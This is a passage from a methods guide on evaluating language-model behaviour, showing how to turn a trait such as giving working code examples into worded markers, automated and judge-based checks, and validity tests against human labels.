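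Finally, 25 models, instructed to commit to one action, responded to each scenario 20 times in their own words. Gemini 3 Flash judged which action each response recommended, and its judgments matched the researchers' on all 100 responses they checked by hand.

The two opposed actions make the trait checkable. In one scenario, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland but has not looked at their savings or work schedule. Readers can easily see whether an answer recommends booking, even though they can't search it for "impulsiveness". Grok 4 recommended booking, while all ten annotators preferred to wait. But "recommends booking now" is a marker for only this scenario, so the method suits a fixed set of test requests better than ordinary conversations.

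The annotators' choices also help to separate the trait from common sense. If nearly everyone would wait, a model that recommends waiting may only be following a norm. Scenarios on which people disagree reveal more about a model's own tendency. Even when the annotators were almost evenly split, a model's repeated responses agreed with one another more than 91 per cent of the time on average. However, the models were instructed to choose one action, which can make a model that would normally set out both options look more decisive than it is.

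An existing instrument saves effort and may allow comparison with people, but it only covers what its designers cared about. Taubenfeld and colleagues dropped 105 of their 260 statements because the statements did not fit a model that gives advice. Questionnaires for people also omit behaviours that matter in a model, such as forgetting imports when writing code. An adapted instrument therefore still needs additional candidates from one of the other methods.

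### Why a model's description of itself is not a marker

A model's description of its coding answers often doesn't match the answers themselves. Giving the model the questionnaire, or asking whether it answers coding questions with working examples, is therefore unreliable, though it would be much easier than examining its answers.

Taubenfeld and colleagues compared models' ratings of themselves with their recommendations, using only scenarios on which fewer than 70 per cent of annotators agreed. All 25 models rated their impulsiveness below the midpoint of a seven-point scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This suggests a mismatch between self-ratings and behaviour, but the comparison is hard to interpret because recommending the impulsive action half the time need not represent the same degree of impulsiveness as the midpoint of the scale. The models'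 self-ratings also often failed to predict which of them would behave more impulsively than others, which is stronger evidence of a mismatch.

One possible explanation is that questionnaires written for people use the wrong concepts for models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this with 300 new items about behaviour typical of models, such as unnecessary refusals and unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. Their answers were highly consistent and fell into five groups, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

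He then collected 2,500 answers from the same models to ordinary requests. People rated 300 of these on the same five qualities, and a panel of three models rated all 2,500. The average correlation between a model's description of itself and the human ratings was only .09, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Noise in the human ratings does not fully explain this result, since they correlated at .51 with the panel's ratings.

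People rated guardedness, meaning how cautious a model is, more reliably than any other quality, but their ratings had a correlation of −.14 with the models' self-descriptions. Claude Opus 4.6's questionnaire answers placed it far below average for guardedness, while human raters placed it slightly above.

Verbosity was a partial exception. Models' self-descriptions correlated with human ratings at .40, although with only 25 models even this could be chance. Self-described verbosity barely predicted the number of words a model wrote, with a correlation of .12, so asking a model about its verbosity is a poor substitute for counting its words.

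Having another model confirm the self-description may not help. For responsiveness, self-description correlated at .53 with the panel's ratings but only .18 with human ratings. Contreras treats this difference as only suggestive because it comes from one test with few models. Still, a self-description and a judge could agree with each other while both differ from what people see.

A model's self-description can still suggest candidate markers. If the description includes a habit of putting sample input in examples, that habit is worth looking for in the model's answers.

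### Twelve candidates for the coding trait

For the coding trait, it helps to divide the earlier facets into four. The code must answer the question, and the answer should be economical, with little besides the example. The requirement that the user can run the code without adding anything becomes two facets: the code must be complete, and it must be usable at once, without the user having to assemble it from different parts of the answer. Working down from these four facets produces most of the obvious candidate markers, including imports, correct results and short explanations.

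Suppose two labellers then compare ten answers that clearly have the trait with ten that lack it. They notice that the answers with the trait open with code, have fewer headings, contain less prose and offer one method instead of several. Some of the answers without the trait also contain code, but they split it into several fragments or include a comment such as "the rest of your code goes here". The labellers had not thought of either problem when working down from the trait.

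Next, they compare only answers to the same request with similar amounts of prose. The scattered fragments and the gaps still separate the two groups, so length alone does not explain them. For the headings, they use the test from Yang and colleagues and write a strong answer with several headings. The answer is still plainly a working example, so they drop headings as a candidate.

The labellers also look at what the two groups share. Both invented answers about ISO dates name the right method, so looking only for differences would miss the choice of method. The labellers add choice of method to the list because an answer with an unsuitable method is less likely to work.

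Some of the candidates overlap. For example, code that runs must have its imports, but checking the imports separately helps to show why an answer failed. The last column provisionally classifies each candidate as part of the trait or only evidence of it. The 60-word limit is still an invented figure.

| Facet | Candidate marker | Found by | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable at once | The answer opens with code | Comparing | Evidence |
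| Usable at once | One block contains all the code | Comparing | Evidence |
| Usable at once | The code runs without an error | Working down | Part |
| Complete | The code includes every import it needs | Working down | Part |
| Complete | The code creates every variable it uses | Working down | Part |
| Complete | The code has no gaps, except for values only the user knows | Comparing | Part |
| Answers the question | The code gives the right result for the user's task | Working down | Part |
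| Answers the question | The code uses any language or library the user named | Working down | Part |
| Answers the question | The code uses a method suited to the task | Comparing | Evidence |
| Economical | The prose outside the code is at most 60 words | Both | Evidence |
| Economical | The answer gives one method, unless the user asked for alternatives | Comparing | Evidence |
| Economical | The code has no steps that the task does not need | Working down | Evidence |

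## Writing a check for each marker

The twelve candidates for the coding trait are still short phrases. "The code has no gaps" is clear enough in conversation, but two people applying it to a thousand answers would soon disagree about cases they hadn't anticipated. Each marker therefore needs exact wording and a procedure for deciding whether an answer meets it. The wording comes first, because anyone writing a procedure for a vague marker has to decide what the marker means.

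### Wording the marker

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists nine ways a rubric can go wrong, based on experts' comments on 85 rubrics. Some concern the rubric as a whole, such as a missing criterion or badly chosen weights. Four concern the wording of a single criterion and apply equally well to markers. The criterion may combine several requirements, rely on a subjective term, give the checker nothing to check against, or demand more than the task does.

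A marker should state one requirement. "The code is complete, correct and short" states three, so it is unclear whether a correct but long answer meets it. It should be split into three markers. *Beyond Fluency* (Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues, 2026) follows the same rule in a set of questions about Saudi dialect, so that an answer can never be both right and wrong under a single criterion. A marker that contains "and" often states more than one requirement. A marker that asks for "every import it needs" still states only one, even if the code needs four imports, because leaving out any of them has the same effect.

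Some markers will depend on each other. Aich and colleagues give the example of code that must compile before it can pass its tests. They don't count this as duplication as long as the two criteria measure different things.

Bundled criteria can also look better than they are. When Aich and colleagues merged pairs of criteria in 60 expert-written rubrics, a model rated the merged criteria as more relevant to the task on average, probably because each covered more of it. Choosing the markers that seem most relevant will therefore tend to favour bundled ones.

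The output must also show whether the marker is present. "The example is convenient to use" fails this test because people find different things convenient. "One block contains all the code" is better because it is a specific feature that makes code convenient, and anyone can see whether it is there.

A marker can be clearly worded and still be undecidable. A checker can't apply "The code gives the right result" without knowing what the right result is. Aich and colleagues describe a rubric for totalling 30 invoices that requires the totals to be correct but never lists them. For the ISO date question, a marker that states the expected result could read "Given 2026-10-07T14:30:00, the code produces a date object for 7 October 2026 at 14:30".

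*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented customer-service case to show what can happen otherwise. A shop gives customers 30 days to return electronics, but a model tells a customer that they have 60. If the rubric only asks for answers to be helpful, factual and clear, a judge may score this answer highly because it reads well. A repaired marker would be "Every return period in the answer matches the shop's policy", and the judge would need to see the policy to check it. So "decidable from the output" has to include whatever comes with the output, such as the request and any documents the user supplied.

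Each marker also needs a stated condition for "not applicable". For example, "The code includes its imports" doesn't apply to an answer that sorts a list with Python's built-in `sorted` function, which needs no import. Suppose that 100 answers contain code, 30 of them need no imports, and 56 of the other 70 include all of theirs. Excluding the 30 gives a pass rate of 56 out of 70, or 80 per cent. Counting them as passes raises the rate to 86 per cent, and counting them as failures lowers it to 56 per cent. The corrected marker is "The code includes every import it needs; not applicable if it needs none".

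The condition must not exempt answers that have the fault the marker is meant to find. If an answer with no code counted as "not applicable", a model could avoid failing by describing the method in prose, which is the opposite of the trait. An answer without code should therefore fail every marker about the code when the request is a trigger.

The catalogue of nine defects does not include a missing condition of this kind, but Roy and colleagues do check for it, because one of their five tests is whether a criterion's scope is clear. They also found that, on one dataset, the average share of a rubric's criteria that applied to a request ranged from 3 to 82 per cent, depending on how the rubric was produced. Near the bottom of that range, the result would depend almost entirely on how "not applicable" is handled. When Roy and colleagues rewrite a criterion, they allow only one such condition,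 which seems sensible because people will struggle to consistently apply a marker with three exceptions.

The easiest markers to check are often too rigid. "The code calls `datetime.fromisoformat`" can be checked with a single text search, but it fails a correct answer that uses `strptime`, another standard method. A better marker is "The code uses any method that can parse the date in the request". Aich and colleagues give a good example in their rubric for Python code that reads a CSV file (a table stored as plain text). It gives points for correct parsing, handling commas inside quotation marks and a brief usage example, but doesn't require a particular library. Requiring one would be reasonable if the user had asked for it.

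They also object to criteria that penalise sensible caution. The 60-word limit on prose could penalise an answer for including a necessary warning that the code deletes files, so such a warning should probably not count towards the limit.

The usual way to avoid rigidity is to specify what the code must achieve and leave the method open. This makes checking more work, because somebody has to run the code to see whether it achieves the specified result, whereas a text search is enough to find a method's name.

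Aich and colleagues' results suggest that a model can't yet be relied on to find these defects. They introduced one type of defect at a time into the 60 rubrics and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name it, or to answer that there was none. It was right for 57 per cent of the 540 rubrics it was given. It recognised only 18 per cent of the undamaged rubrics as undamaged, and it missed all 60 cases in which the criteria gave the checker nothing to check against. A statistical classifier based on 17 measurements of each rubric reached 75 per cent, but it compared each damaged rubric with its undamaged original, which isn't available for a new draft.

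Two people who apply a draft marker to the same ten answers will probably find more of its faults. But only a comparison with trait labels can show whether a well-worded marker separates answers that have the trait from answers that lack it.

### Choosing a program, execution or a judge

Roy and colleagues observe that people can often check quality directly when an output has a verifiable answer, as with mathematics or executable code, and otherwise tend to use a judge. The markers of a single trait can be divided the same way.

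A program is the best choice when the property is visible in the text, such as the number of words before the code. It gives the same result every time and takes almost no resources to run, but it applies its rule literally. Execution, which means running the code, suits markers about what the code does, but it takes more work because somebody has to prepare an environment. A judge is for markers that depend on meaning, such as whether a method suits the task.

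The table lists a check for each of the twelve candidates. The checks are for answers to a request that is a trigger, and an answer without code has already failed every marker about code.

| Marker | Check | Not applicable when |
|---|---|---|
| The answer opens with code | Program | Never |
| One block contains all the code | Execution | The task needs several files |
| The code runs without an error | Execution | The check cannot imitate a system that the code needs |
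| The code includes every import it needs | Program | The code needs none |
| The code creates every variable it uses | Program | The code needs none |
| The code has no gaps, except for values only the user knows | Judge | Never |
| The code gives the right result for the user's task | Execution | Nobody can state the expected result in advance |
| The code uses any language or library the user named | Program | The user named none |
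| The code uses a method suited to the task | Judge | Never |
| The prose outside the code is at most 60 words | Program | The user also asked for an explanation |
| The answer gives one method | Judge | The user asked for alternatives |
| The code has no steps that the task does not need | Judge | Never |

Several of these conditions depend only on the request. A person can decide whether they hold once per request, before any model answers, and reuse that decision for every answer. This takes less work than asking a judge each time, and it ensures that the same markers apply to every model.

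Some markers need more than one kind of check. A program can search for common signs of a gap in code, such as a comment containing "your code here", but models indicate gaps in many other ways. It makes sense to let the program catch the obvious cases and send the rest to a judge.

### Three checks for coding answers

Models usually put a line of three backticks above and below code, often with the name of the language after the first three. In the checks below, a *code block* is the text between these lines. Each check returns "met", "not met" or "not applicable". The second can also return "undecided" when something other than the answer may have caused a failure.

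The first check decides whether the answer opens with code.

1. Find the code blocks. Keep those in the language the user asked about, and set aside the others and any that contain only install commands.
2. If no block remains, return "not met".
3. Count the words before the first remaining block, splitting the text at spaces and leaving out the blocks set aside in step 1.
4. Return "met" if there are at most 15 words (an invented limit). Otherwise return "not met".

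A limit of zero would fail an answer that begins "Here is a short example", which is needlessly rigid.

The first step matters because many code blocks aren't the kind of example the user wanted. *Developer-LLM Conversations* (Zhong, Zou and Adams, 2025) collected 587,568 conversations in which a model had produced at least one code block labelled with a language. In this dataset, CodeChat, JSON and Python each made up 20 per cent of the code and Bash 16 per cent. JSON is a data format, and people use Bash to run commands, such as those that install packages. If a user asks about Python, a JSON or Bash block may only be preparation for the example.

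The second check decides whether the code runs.

1. Select the code blocks as in the first check. If none remains, return "not met".
2. Start a new environment with a fixed version of the language and a fixed list of packages.
3. Run any install commands that the answer contains.
4. Add anything the user supplied with the request, such as a file or a function.
5. Run the code exactly as written, for at most 30 seconds (an invented limit).
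6. Return "met" if it finishes without an error and "not met" if the answer causes an error. Return "undecided" if it runs out of time or the environment causes the error.

Each answer must run in a new environment because a variable or package left over from one answer could let the next one run when it would otherwise fail. The language version can also change the verdict. If the date in Answer A ended in a Z, the same code would fail in Python 3.10 and run in Python 3.11. The people preparing the check should choose the version and the packages before they see any answers, then use the same ones for every model.

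Running out of time counts as "undecided" because some programs, such as web servers, are supposed to run until somebody stops them. Since nobody has reviewed the code, the environment should have no access to real files or accounts.

An answer that only defines a function passes this check, because it finishes without an error even if the function would crash when called. The marker for the right result has to detect such a crash, and neither marker rules out code written only to pass a check.

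The third check decides whether the prose is short.

1. If the user also asked for an explanation, return "not applicable".
2. Remove all the code blocks, including install commands.
3. Add back any comment in the code that runs for more than five lines (an invented limit).
4. Count the words that remain, including headings, lists and tables, by splitting the text at spaces.
5. Return "met" if there are at most 60 words. Otherwise return "not met".

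The third step is a compromise. It ignores short comments but stops a model from putting a whole essay in one.

Even a simple word limit needs a definition of a word. Splitting at spaces gives nine words of prose for Answer A, while splitting at punctuation as well gives ten, because "3.11" becomes two words. `datetime.datetime.fromisoformat` is one word by the first method and three by the second. Aich and colleagues describe the same problem in a requirement for exactly 20 pages that doesn't specify formatting. Either way of counting words works, as long as it is the same for every answer.

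### Awkward cases

Each check has to treat install commands differently. Suppose an answer begins with `pip install python-dateutil` in its own block, followed by four paragraphs of prose and then the example. The first check skips the block, because otherwise it would count the answer as opening with code. The second check has to run the command, because it specifies which packages the answer needs. The third check ignores the command because it is not explanation.

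The second check shouldn't work out the packages from the import lines, because a package's import name can differ from its own name. For instance, code imports `python-dateutil` as `dateutil`. If the answer uses a package that is neither on the fixed list nor in an install command, the check returns "not met", since a user without that package would see an error too.

Some code is a fragment meant for the user's own project. A user might paste in a function and ask how to make it retry after a failure. The most useful answer may be three lines that use the names in that function but would fail if run alone. Adding the user's code in step 4 solves this if the request contains the code and the answer makes clear where the lines go.

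If the user mentions a project without showing it, the people preparing the check can write a small stand-in for it before they see any answers. If that is too much work, they can treat the marker as not applicable and ask a judge whether the fragment relies only on things the user mentioned.

The check should run code exactly as written, except for credentials. The labellers decided to allow a placeholder for the user's password, but code that contains one will usually fail when it tries to log in. The check can replace the placeholder with a test value and connect the code to a mock version of the service, or return "not applicable" if no mock version exists. It should not fill in anything else. For example, if a comment tells the user to write the rest of a function, the answer is incomplete, and completing it would hide the fault.

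Several code blocks in an answer may be parts of one program, alternative solutions, or versions of the code before and after a change. A reasonable rule is to join the blocks in order and run them together. If that fails, the check runs each block separately in a new environment and accepts the answer if one of them gives the expected result. Finishing without an error is not enough, because a block with only an import line would do that.

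The check for "One block contains all the code" should also test each block separately when the joined version works. Otherwise, an example that the user has to assemble would also pass.

### When a check's name is misleading

A ready-made tool can save the work of writing a check, but the name of its result may not match what it measures. For example, Zhong and colleagues studied code quality in CodeChat using *static analysis*, in which a program examines code without running it. They used Pylint for Python and Cppcheck for C++. In the models' first replies, 30.8 per cent of Python snippets had an undefined variable and 20.8 per cent had an import error, while 41.1 per cent of C++ snippets were missing an "include", the line that loads a library.

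The conversations date from April 2023 to July 2025, and the models range from GPT-3.5 to o1, so these rates don't describe current models.

The 20.8 per cent may not accurately measure the marker about imports. Zhong and colleagues interpret import errors as missing import lines, but "import error" could also mean that the code contains the line and the tool could not find the module it names. That would happen if the package was not installed on the computer running the analysis, and Zhong and colleagues don't say whether they installed the packages that the snippets used. They also interpret "missing include" in the C++ result as a missing include line, but the file that the line refers to could be missing instead.

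Two of their other results fit the second interpretation better. They cite an earlier study of human-written Python notebooks, in which import errors made up 61.2 per cent of all errors. The people who wrote those notebooks had presumably run most of their code and would have noticed a missing import line. It seems more likely that the packages they used were not installed where the researchers analysed the notebooks.

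The other result is that, between the first and fifth replies in a conversation, the share of Python snippets with an import error fell from 48.3 to 44.6 per cent, while the share with an undefined variable rose from 23.5 to 32.8 per cent. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the models gradually added missing imports but had trouble keeping track of variables. Both changes could also occur if later replies contain only the code that has changed, since these replies will often leave out the import lines. Import errors would fall because the tool has no module to look for, and undefined variables would rise because the names those lines would have supplied are missing.

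Neither result is conclusive. The simplest way to find out how a particular tool behaves is to run it on *minimal pairs*, which are pairs of outputs that differ in only one chosen respect. The first pair is Answer A and a copy without its import line. The second is Answer A and a copy with an extra line that imports a package that is not installed. If the tool reports an import error only for the copy with the extra line, it is measuring whether modules are available.

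In that case, a marker called "includes imports" that relied on this error would be nearly useless, because it would fail answers that import a package the tester had not installed and pass answers that leave out all their imports. A better check would identify which of the undefined names a library normally supplies. If `datetime` is undefined, the answer has probably left out an import, whereas an undefined `my_orders` is more likely to be a variable.

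The 30.8 per cent for undefined variables doesn't measure missing imports either, because it may include fragments that use names from the user's own project, which could be good answers. The two Python figures also can't be added, because one snippet may have both errors. In JavaScript, 75.3 per cent of first snippets had an undefined variable, but code for web pages routinely uses names that the browser supplies, and a tool not set up for browser code might report those as undefined.

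### Checks that use a judge

A judge needs more than the marker's name. For "The code has no gaps", the instructions might read as follows:

> Context: The code should be complete, so the user can run it without adding anything.  
> Marker: The code has no gaps, except for values that only the user knows.  
> A gap is a place where the user has to write code, such as a comment in place of the body of a function. A placeholder for a password is not a gap.  
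> Quote the line that decides your answer, or write "none". Then answer "met" or "not met".

The first line gives the facet. Qian and colleagues used similar instructions, telling the judge to treat the headings above each criterion only as context and to give evidence with each verdict. Their judges did slightly better when they saw these headings.

Their experiment also indicates how often judges make mistakes. For each request, they began with an answer, revised where necessary to meet all the experts' criteria. They then changed as little as possible to break one criterion, several criteria under the same heading, or several under different headings. They kept an edited answer only if it still met all the other criteria. The judges gave a verdict on every criterion, and the table shows the percentage of answers for which all the verdicts were correct.

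| What the edit broke | Edited answers | DeepSeek, criterion alone | DeepSeek, with headings | Llama, criterion alone | Llama, with headings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One criterion | 1,498 | 26.8 | 30.8 | 33.9 | 37.3 |
| Several under one heading | 1,482 | 11.7 | 12.2 | 14.2 | 16.5 |
| Several under different headings | 1,409 | 23.9 | 28.2 | 40.6 | 41.9 |

These figures are low partly because a single mistake makes the whole result wrong. If a judge is right about each marker with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent, it is right about all *n* markers with probability *pⁿ*. For twelve markers and a *p* of 0.9 (an invented figure), this is 28 per cent. So the judges may have been right about most individual criteria. But a judge with a *p* of 0.9 would still make an average of 1.2 mistakes per answer, which is a lot if somebody wants to know exactly what is wrong with one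 answer.

Both judges did worst when the broken criteria were under the same heading. They did much better when the faults were under different headings, so having several faults to find is unlikely to be the reason. Perhaps a judge that finds one fault tends to miss similar ones, or perhaps it confuses criteria that are close in meaning. For the coding trait, a missing import and a missing variable both come under completeness, and both stop the code from running, which is another reason to check these two markers with a program. When two markers under the same heading both need a judge, the judge's instructions should explain how they differ.

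Qian and colleagues replaced the headings with unrelated ones in two random samples to test whether the judges used the meaning of the headings or just benefited from a longer prompt. Llama did worse with the wrong headings for every type of edit. DeepSeek also did worse when the edit broke several criteria, but when it broke only one, the wrong headings made almost no difference. DeepSeek scored 23.8 per cent with the right headings and 23.6 with the wrong ones in one sample, and 21.2 and 21.5 in the other. At least some of DeepSeek's gain on single faults may therefore be unrelated to the facet.

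Including the facet takes one line, so it is worth doing, but the gain is too small to make an unreliable judge reliable. Somebody still has to compare the judge's verdicts on each marker with a person's on a sample of answers. That sample should include answers with two faults in the same facet, since the judge is most likely to get these wrong.

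## Testing whether the markers track the trait

A marker can be clearly worded and accurately checked but still have little to do with the trait. To test whether markers track the trait, people label a batch of answers for the trait, run the checks on the same answers, and compare the results.

### Trait labels as the yardstick

The test needs a new batch of answers because some of the candidate markers came from comparing answers that people had already labelled. Those markers would separate the labelled answers well even if the differences between them were coincidences.

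The labellers need to be new as well, because they must not have seen the markers. A labeller who knows that "opens with code" is on the list will probably look at the first line and label the answer accordingly. The marker will then appear to predict a label that it helped to produce. Labellers should see the trait statement, the request and the answer, but not the model's name. For the coding trait they should also run the code, since a missing import is easy to overlook when reading.

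Even careful labellers may not agree very well. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior—and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) put agreement between human raters of emotional-support conversations at about .45, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated rankings. They cite earlier research in which agreement stayed low even with 100 ratings per item, partly because raters' judgements varied with their identity and culture.

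Labellers should agree more on coding answers, because they can settle part of the question by running the code. But .45 is not unusual for open-ended work. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) used a dataset in which three experts had scored answers to varied instructions. The experts' scores correlated at .35 for the easier instructions and .52 for the harder ones.

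Low agreement between labellers limits how strongly any marker can correlate with their labels. Even if a marker matched the trait perfectly, its correlation with the labels could not be expected to exceed the square root of the labels' *reliability*, which is the share of the variation in the labels that doesn't come from the labellers' inconsistency. If one person's labels have a reliability of .45, the ceiling is √.45, or .67. Contreras estimated this ceiling at between .55 and .78 for the five qualities in his study, even though each model's score averaged about 37 ratings. A correlation of .5 can therefore be close to the highest anyone could observe.

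More labellers raise the ceiling. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* labellers as *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *r* is the reliability of one labeller. With *r* at .45, three labellers reach .71, which raises the ceiling to .84. However, the formula assumes that the labellers' mistakes are independent. If all three favour long answers, averaging their labels won't remove that bias.

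The same thing happens with yes-or-no labels. Suppose, hypothetically, that a marker matches the trait perfectly in 200 answers, half of which have the trait, but the labellers mislabel 10 answers in each half. The marker will hold for 90 of the 100 answers labelled as having the trait and for 10 of the other 100. It will look good but imperfect, and the counts won't show that the labels are at fault.

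When people agree so little, researchers may turn to model judges for the labels. Huang and colleagues rely largely on agreement between judges from five model families, though they accept that this does not replace a trial in which people use the same rubric. Raters, human or model, can agree because they make the same mistake. *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) describes a study in which ChatGPT and human raters scored speed-dating transcripts for attraction. Their scores correlated with each other at .21 to .35, but only at about .12 with whether the couple had exchanged contact details. Both had taken negative wording as a sign of rejection, when in these conversations it weakly predicted attraction.

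That example also counts against human labels, but judges can exaggerate a habit that is only mild in people. In Contreras's data, judges' ratings of verbosity correlated at .87 with the number of words a model wrote, while people's ratings correlated at .44. Word count would therefore look like an excellent marker of verbosity when tested against judges' labels, but a mediocre one when tested against people's.

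### Four markers and 200 answers

Suppose labellers find 100 answers with the coding trait and 100 without it. The checks count how many answers in each group meet each of four markers. "Contains code" is the minimum that the other checks presuppose, and "prose under 120 words" doubles the earlier limit. All the counts are invented.

| Marker | With the trait | Without the trait | Precision | Recall | Likelihood ratio |
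|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains code | 98 | 80 | 55% | 98% | 1.2 |
| Opens with code | 80 | 30 | 73% | 80% | 2.7 |
| Runs as pasted | 85 | 15 | 85% | 85% | 5.7 |
| Prose under 120 words | 75 | 40 | 65% | 75% | 1.9 |

*Precision* is the share of answers meeting the marker that have the trait. For "opens with code", 110 answers meet the marker and 80 of them have the trait, so precision is 80/110, or 73 per cent. *Recall* is the share of answers with the trait that meet the marker, here 80 out of 100. The *likelihood ratio* is recall divided by the share of answers without the trait that meet the marker. Here it is 0.80/0.30, so an answer with the trait is about 2.7 times as likely to open with code as an answer without it.

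The likelihood ratio is the most useful of the three because precision depends on how common the trait is. Half of the answers in this batch have the trait. If only 100 of 1,000 ordinary answers had it, "runs as pasted" would hold for 85 of those and for 135 of the other 900, so its precision would fall from 85 to 39 per cent. The likelihood ratio would still be 5.7, as long as the answers in each group resembled the ones in the test and nobody had trained the model to meet the markers.

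The ratio also shows how much one marker should change someone's mind. If an answer meets the marker, the odds that it has the trait are the earlier odds multiplied by the ratio. When 100 answers in 1,000 have the trait, the earlier odds are 1 to 9. Multiplying by 5.7 gives about 0.63 to 1, which is the same 39 per cent. Multiplying the ratios of several markers would be a mistake because markers overlap, and any method for scoring them jointly has to allow for that.

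These figures clearly support keeping "runs as pasted". "Contains code" can be dropped, because meeting it barely changes the odds that an answer has the trait. Failing it is informative, since 20 answers without the trait lack code and only 2 with the trait do, but an answer without code also fails "runs as pasted". "Opens with code" is useful evidence of the trait. "Prose under 120 words" is doubtful, since its ratio of 1.9 could mean that it tracks brevity and only incidentally the trait.

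The exceptions are worth rereading. The statement of the trait defines a working example as code that the user can run, so it is odd that, of the answers with the trait, 2 contain no code and 15 contain code that does not run. Perhaps the labellers were lenient, or the environment lacked a package that the user would have had. The 15 answers that run but lack the trait are less surprising. Some may print today's date when the user asked how to parse a date, and a different marker should catch that fault.

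Even 200 answers leave considerable uncertainty. The 95 per cent range is roughly 3.5 to 9.1 for "runs as pasted", 1.9 to 3.7 for "opens with code" and 1.4 to 2.4 for "prose under 120 words". The last two ranges overlap, so their order could change in another batch. Testing many candidates at once also makes a false positive more likely. If twelve independent markers were all useless, there would be a 46 per cent chance that at least one would pass a test at the 5 per cent level by luck.

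If someone tries limits of 60, 90 and 120 words on a batch of answers and keeps the best, the ratio for that batch will overstate how well the limit works. Choosing the limit on half of the answers and calculating the ratio on the other half avoids this. Leaving out borderline answers also makes every marker look better than it will in ordinary use, so it helps to label some of them and report their results separately.

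### Convergent and discriminant validity

A marker that tracks the coding trait should not track brevity just as well. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, summarise this requirement by saying that a test's results should correlate with those of tests of similar things, and only with those. A measure has *convergent validity* if it agrees with other measures of the same trait, and *discriminant validity* if it does not agree strongly with measures of different traits.

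People often skip this testing. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language model benchmarks published between 2018 and 2024 and found that 53 per cent had any evidence that they measured what they were said to measure. Only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

Comparing the markers with trait labels tests convergence, but the test is more convincing alongside a measure that has different weaknesses. For the coding trait, someone could give the answers to a few programmers and record who gets a working result within five minutes. This would also test *criterion validity*, which is agreement with an outcome that people care about for its own sake.

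In *What Makes ChatGPT Effective for Software Issue Resolution?*, Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues (2025) used outcomes of this kind. They collected 686 ChatGPT conversations that developers had shared in GitHub discussions of software problems between January 2023 and April 2024. They counted a conversation as helpful if developers praised it, reacted with an approving emoji, used its ideas or adopted its code. By this standard, 62 per cent were helpful, and these tended to be shorter and more readable than the rest.

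This gives a little support to "short prose" as a marker. ChatGPT also did better on simple problems, which probably need shorter conversations, so the brevity itself may not have helped. Ehsani and colleagues studied whole conversations with models from that period, and they measured usefulness, but an answer can be useful without being a working example. Some developers presumably also found an answer helpful and left no trace of it.

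A plausible marker can completely fail to match human ratings of the trait. Contreras counted words typical of refusals as a possible marker of guardedness. Across 25 models, this count correlated at −.42 with people's ratings of guardedness, so models that used more of these words tended to be rated *less* guarded. He therefore did not use the count. Without the ratings, a researcher could easily have published it as a ranking of models by guardedness.

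To test discrimination in the 200 coding answers, other labellers could mark each answer as curt or not. Suppose they call 80 answers curt, and short prose holds for 70 of those and for 45 of the other 120 (invented figures). The likelihood ratio for curtness is then 2.3, compared with 1.9 for the trait, so the marker is better at finding curt answers than at finding working examples. If "runs as pasted" holds for 41 of the curt answers and 59 of the others, its ratio for curtness is 1.0, so it has almost no connection with curtness in this sample.

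It helps to have different people label the two traits, because someone who has just judged an answer pleasantly concise may rate its code more generously. Researchers call this tendency a *halo*. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) estimates the halo in scores that LLM judges and people gave to different qualities of the same essays. On one set of essays, the estimates were .36 and .47 for the two human raters, and the median for the LLM judges was .19. On another set, they were .53 and .59 for the people and .37 for the judges.

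Those figures depend heavily on the method of calculation, so they are not good evidence in favour of judges. The same human raters had values of only .00 to .26 when the calculation left the judges out. Comparing halo values from different studies is therefore pointless, and the only practical conclusion is that both human raters and judges need to be checked for halo.

Agreement among the markers does not establish either kind of validity. The Contreras questionnaire, which barely predicted behaviour, had an internal consistency of .93 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) adds that such a coefficient partly reflects how much the scored answers differ. The same judge could look more reliable on a mixture of excellent and terrible answers than on answers that are all fairly good.

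When a marker needs a judge, rerunning the same instructions reveals only random variation. Rewording the instructions is a better test because they are part of the measurement. Pita describes a case in which adding worked examples to the instructions reversed a model's error. The model had found appeals to authority in text 96 per cent more often than people did, and afterwards it found them 38 per cent less often.

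### Minimal pairs in both directions

A marker and a trait may occur together in most ordinary answers without one depending on the other. Testing for dependence requires finding or creating answers that have only one of the two. Pita describes an experiment by McCoy and colleagues with models that had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models tended to answer yes when the sentences shared most of their words, a rule that usually gives the right answer. On pairs where it gave the wrong answer, their accuracy fell below 10 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

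Minimal pairs do the same for markers. Some pairs change the marker but keep the trait, and others remove the trait but keep the marker. The examples in the table start from Answer A, the short working example about ISO dates.

| Marker | Change the marker, keep the trait | Keep the marker, remove the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Opens with code | Put 20 words of background above the code | Misspell `fromisoformat` |
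| Prose under 120 words | Add three paragraphs on the history of ISO 8601 below the code | Delete the import line |
| Runs as pasted | Not possible | Make the code use today's date and parse nothing |

The middle column shows whether the trait needs the marker. Answer A would still be a working example without its early start or its short prose, but not if its code stopped running. The last column shows whether the marker is enough by itself, and none of the three markers is.

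These edits also need labels. Whoever makes a pair knows what it is supposed to show, so other people should judge whether the trait survived the edit. Each of them should see only one answer from each pair, mixed in with unrelated answers, because people who see two nearly identical answers side by side may look for the difference and make too much of it.

In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used two kinds of edit to test judges that had to decide whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. Some edits altered only the claim's length, formatting or tone. Others changed the correct verdict, for example by extending a result from one river basin to all basins. Human annotators determined which edits changed the correct verdict, and at least 75 per cent agreement was required.

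They reported two quantities:

- *S* is the share of harmless edits after which the judge keeps its verdict.
- *R* is the share of edits that change the correct verdict after which the judge changes its own.

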